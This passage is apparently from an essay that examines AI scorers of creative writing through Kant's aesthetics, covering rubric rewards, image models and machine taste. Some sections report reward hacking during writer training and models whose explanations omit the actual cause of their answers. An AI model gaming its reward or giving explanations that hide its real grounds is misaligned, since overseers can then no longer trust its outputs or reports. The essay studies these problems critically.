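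The difference between grounds and predictors matters in practice. Suppose worn patches on a museum's floor predict which paintings visitors like, and the museum begins to pay its curators for worn patches. The curators would soon sand the floor in front of dull paintings, and the patches would no longer predict visitors' verdicts. Similarly, when a writer is trained to get high ratings from a scorer, any feature that accompanied readers' pleasure without contributing to it stops predicting that pleasure.

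### Scoring by written criteria

Some developers replace the scorer's hidden pattern with criteria that people can read. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model receives a question and an ideal answer, then writes a list of weighted criteria, each labelled "Essential", "Important", "Optional" or "Pitfall". The score then follows from a rule that anyone can check. If a list had one essential, one important and one optional criterion, weighted 5, 3 and 1, an answer that met all but the important one would score 6 out of 9.

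The method suits questions whose answers depend on facts. Essential criteria cover critical facts or safety, and an answer that misses one is invalid. Style is "Optional", meaning nice to have. But style is much of what matters in a poem, and there is no ideal poem to write the criteria from. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of such methods, says that breaking quality down into criteria lets people check it where no correct answer exists. But this only checks whether a text meets the criteria, and people still need some reason to think that texts meeting them are good.

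It is hard to write a criterion that gives such a reason. "The last paragraph contradicts the first" is easy to check, and the lighthouse story meets it, but so do many careless stories. "The ending is moving" would count in a story's favour if true, but to check it, someone has to be moved by the ending, or at least have the taste to tell that it is moving. We should expect this from Sibley's work on aesthetic terms, because ordinary features never guarantee that such a term applies. When a model ticks "The ending is moving", it is again predicting how readers would respond, and we can't inspect that verdict as we can the rule that adds up the points.

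The annotators for *Beyond Correctness* also had a written scale, whose top rating required "genuine creativity, stylistic flair, and deep engagement". They still needed eight hours of training, in which they rated 50 examples and discussed their disagreements. This fits Kant's view that taste needs examples more than precepts.

The scorer in *UniCreative* (2026) writes new criteria for each request before comparing two texts, so a wedding speech and a ghost story need not meet the same standards. This works well for what Kant calls adherent beauty, where people judge a thing partly by what it is supposed to be. But the criteria come from the request, while Kant thinks other poets have to gather a poem's rule from the poem itself. If a ghost story succeeded because it was never frightening, a scorer using criteria written in advance would probably give it a lower score.

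Rules might be better at excluding bad writing than at identifying good writing. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a system that adds written penalties while a model learns to write. At step 10, the system added a penalty for "circular pseudo-profound dialogue", in which characters exchange dramatic lines that contradict each other or mean nothing. It added another at step 15 for garbled text, and another at step 55 for characters who lecture each other on philosophy in long, unbroken paragraphs.

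Hardly anyone would defend garbled text, but the other two penalties have exceptions. Ivan Karamazov's story of the Grand Inquisitor, in Dostoevsky's novel, is a long philosophical speech, and many readers think it is the best chapter in the book. Playwrights have also used circular dialogue on purpose. The penalties would be false as rules about all fiction, but they may still be right nearly every time for the model in question, since its characters' speeches are presumably not as good as Ivan's.

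### Whether the stated reason produced the score

Suppose the scorer picks the lighthouse story and adds that its ending is surprising. Readers may agree with the verdict and also find the ending surprising, but the scorer may have picked the story for some other reason.

The usual ways of training scorers give little reason to trust that their explanations state the grounds of their verdicts. A scorer that learns by imitation produces the kind of explanation another model would write. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on the verdict, so a scorer isn't penalized for an irrelevant explanation if its verdict is right. Fein and colleagues looked for features of judges' explanations that went with correct verdicts. Verdicts were correct 14.8 percentage points more often when the explanation discussed the plot, but most other features made little difference. Even the plot result may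 only mean that stories with clear plots are easier to compare.

A better test is to change the feature that the explanation mentions and see whether the verdict changes. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues did something similar with questions that had correct answers. They gave models worked examples in which the right choice was always "A". This pushed the models towards "A" on new questions and lowered their accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The models' explanations did not mention the pattern and instead gave plausible arguments for the wrong answer, much as people in the choice-blindness experiments praised the earrings on a face they had rejected. The study shows that a fluent explanation can leave out the actual cause, though the models were early ones and the questions were not about taste.

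*RewardExplainer* (2026) studies scorers using the idea of changing a feature. It asks a model to suggest why a scorer preferred one response to another, including shortcuts such as needless length or a confident tone as well as real improvements. Each suggestion must name something that a small edit could add or remove, so one could then make the edit and score the text again. In the lighthouse story, for example, one could change the final count from ten ships to eleven. If the score stayed the same, the missing ship would not have been the reason for the score.

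Testing a scorer with small edits works best for features such as length or headings. Whether an ending is moving depends on nearly everything before it, so nobody can remove that quality and leave the rest of the story unchanged. These tests are therefore likely to be better at exposing shortcuts than at confirming that a scorer responded to something a critic would care about.

A model may favour a story because it wrote the story itself, and its explanation could easily leave this out. For example, a model that praised its own story for its "originality" might be responding to how familiar the wording was. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models were no less biased towards their own work, and were sometimes more biased. Kant's young poet also overrated his own poem until practice sharpened his judgment,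 but greater ability does not seem to correct the models' bias in the same way.

Researchers are also trying to read the causes of an output directly from a model's internal activity. If they succeed, they might find out whether the missing ship affected the score of the lighthouse story.

Even a complete account of that activity would only identify what caused the score. It might list the missing ship, the length of the sentences and the word "lamp", but it would not show which of them makes the story worth admiring.

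### Explanations that work as pointers

If an explanation is meant to direct a reader's attention to something in the work, it hardly matters whether it describes how the scorer reached its verdict. If a scorer's paragraph directs a reader to the two counts of the ships, the reader can go back and compare them. They may then realise that a ship sank while the keeper was asleep, and find the ending terrible where it had seemed flat. The remark has then done what Isenberg thought criticism should do, even if the scorer's verdict depended on the length of the sentences.

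Kant's account allows a scorer to lead a reader to feel pleasure in a story, just as a museum guide can lead visitors to a pleasure they feel for themselves. That pleasure gives the reader a ground for their own verdict. But the scorer has not stated the ground of its own verdict, because the pleasure that justifies calling the story beautiful is the reader's.

Models can easily write such remarks, but we don't yet know whether the remarks help. Researchers could test this by asking people to read a story twice and, between readings, giving some of them a model's remark about it, some a critic's, and some a remark that fits any story. If the model's remarks increased people's pleasure more than the empty ones did, they would be working as criticism. The researchers would need to ask how much people enjoyed the second reading, not whether they accepted the remark. In Wilson's experiment, women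 who had to give reasons for liking posters drifted towards those that were easy to talk about, and a fluent paragraph could have the same effect on readers.

### Whether a machine could judge beauty

A scorer could be perfectly accurate and still make no judgments of beauty. In *The Algorithmic Gaze*, which discusses image generators such as DALL·E and Midjourney, Dwivedi (2025) argues that any current AI system "makes no aesthetic judgment whatsoever". Dwivedi's main reasons are that it feels no pleasure, pursues a goal its developers have set, and follows an algorithm instead of reflecting.

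The point about pleasure is the strongest, because on Kant's definition a verdict that does not rest on the judge's own pleasure is not a judgment of beauty. But it proves only that if a system feels nothing, it has no taste. Dwivedi assumes that these systems feel nothing. Most people would agree, but Kant's theory of beauty could not establish it. Kant also says that beauty is only for beings that are both animal and rational, so he might have excluded even a machine that did feel pleasure.

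Dwivedi's other two reasons are weaker. The first is that developers train an image generator towards a goal, but this doesn't mean the system *wants* anything, and Kant's objection was to pleasures that depend on desire. The second is that the generator runs on algorithms, but a brain presumably follows physical laws, and a person can still enjoy a rose. Kant claims that the person applies no rule for *beauty*, which is compatible with strict laws at a lower level.

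Whether people can find machine-made works beautiful is a separate question. Dwivedi says that machine-made images only simulate beauty and are not beautiful in Kant's strict sense. Servaña (2026) disagrees in *Kantian Ontological Æsthetics*, and has the better case. He points out that Kant's four moments describe how a person responds to an object, and that how the object came to exist is not essential to them. Kant requires genius for fine art, but that is part of his account of how people make art. A wallpaper pattern, for example, can be a free beauty whoever or whatever designed it.

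Servaña also argues that only God could explain why people can claim everyone's agreement about beauty, and he thinks machine-made art supports this. If evolution or culture had produced our sense of beauty, he says, we would have no reason to expect systems that work on different principles to make things we find beautiful. But developers train these systems on enormous collections of pictures and texts that people made, chose and captioned. We can expect a system that has learned the patterns in human art to produce things humans like, wherever human taste came from.

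beim Graben (2024), in *A neural network account to Kant's philosophical aesthetics*, suggests that a network could at least model free play. He compares it to a *generative adversarial network*, which consists of two networks trained against each other. A generator, G, makes artificial examples from random input, z. A discriminator, D, receives both real examples, x, and artificial ones, and estimates the probability that each is real. Training aims at

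min over G, max over D of: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where E means the average over many examples. D raises the total by giving real examples high probabilities and artificial ones low probabilities. G lowers it by making examples that D takes for real. In the ideal case, training ends when D can no longer tell them apart and gives everything a probability of one half.

beim Graben identifies the generator with imagination and the discriminator with understanding. When someone listens to music or looks at a painting, he suggests, the two settle into a balance that corresponds to Kant's harmony. He offers this as an analogy and a reconstruction, not as a literal reading of Kant.

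The analogy captures the idea that one capacity proposes and the other constrains, but it fits less well in other respects. The discriminator sorts examples into real and artificial, which is the kind of classification that free play does without. Training also stops being useful once the two networks are in balance, whereas Kant says the play of the mind's powers keeps itself going and strengthens them. The networks can reach a balance on photographs of parking tickets as well as on photographs of roses, so balance alone cannot explain why one pleases and the other does not. Commentators raised the same difficulty about Kant's own argument long before such networks existed.

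A trained scorer resembles only the discriminator, since it assesses works and has nothing that corresponds to imagination. Even a scorer with both parts might not be able to put its grounds into words. Kant remarks, in a passage beim Graben himself quotes, that language can never fully capture an aesthetic idea.

Rusnak (2025), in *Representing Beauty*, makes the bolder claim that trained networks give evidence of an objective order of beauty. He compared how one image model and four others, including one trained on Chinese captions and one trained on images alone, represent photographs that people had classed as aesthetic, unaesthetic or in between. For each photograph, he listed the others that each model placed closest to it, then measured how much the first model's list overlapped with each of the other models' lists. In all four comparisons, the lists overlapped more for the aesthetic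 photographs than for the rest. Rusnak concludes that beauty has a basis in reality and is not only a social construction.

The result could have more ordinary explanations. Photographs that people rate highly may be sharper, with one clear subject, and models may agree about any picture that is easy to make out. The models' training data may also include more pictures of this kind, because people publish their good photographs and delete the blurred ones. One could test this by comparing beautiful and dull photographs that are equally sharp and equally typical of their subjects. If models still agreed more about the beautiful ones, Rusnak's case would be much stronger.

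This kind of agreement is also about which pictures are alike, not which are beautiful. Two librarians might shelve a collection of novels in nearly the same order without having enjoyed any of them. If models did share a pattern that picked out beautiful things, it would be an excellent predictor and might be some sign that people's taste has a common source. But a person who saw no beauty in one of the photographs would still need to look at it again, because knowing that the models agreed would not give them any pleasure in it.

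Scorers could also help produce the agreement they later predict. Dwivedi cites a randomised experiment in which personalised recommendations made people use a service more but narrowed the range of what each person consumed. If one scorer decided which stories everybody saw, readers might grow used to the same kind of story and vote more alike. The next scorer, trained on their votes, would then be more accurate. Recommendations tailored to each person might instead make tastes differ more. In neither case would the change in agreement be evidence about the capacities that Kant thought all people share.
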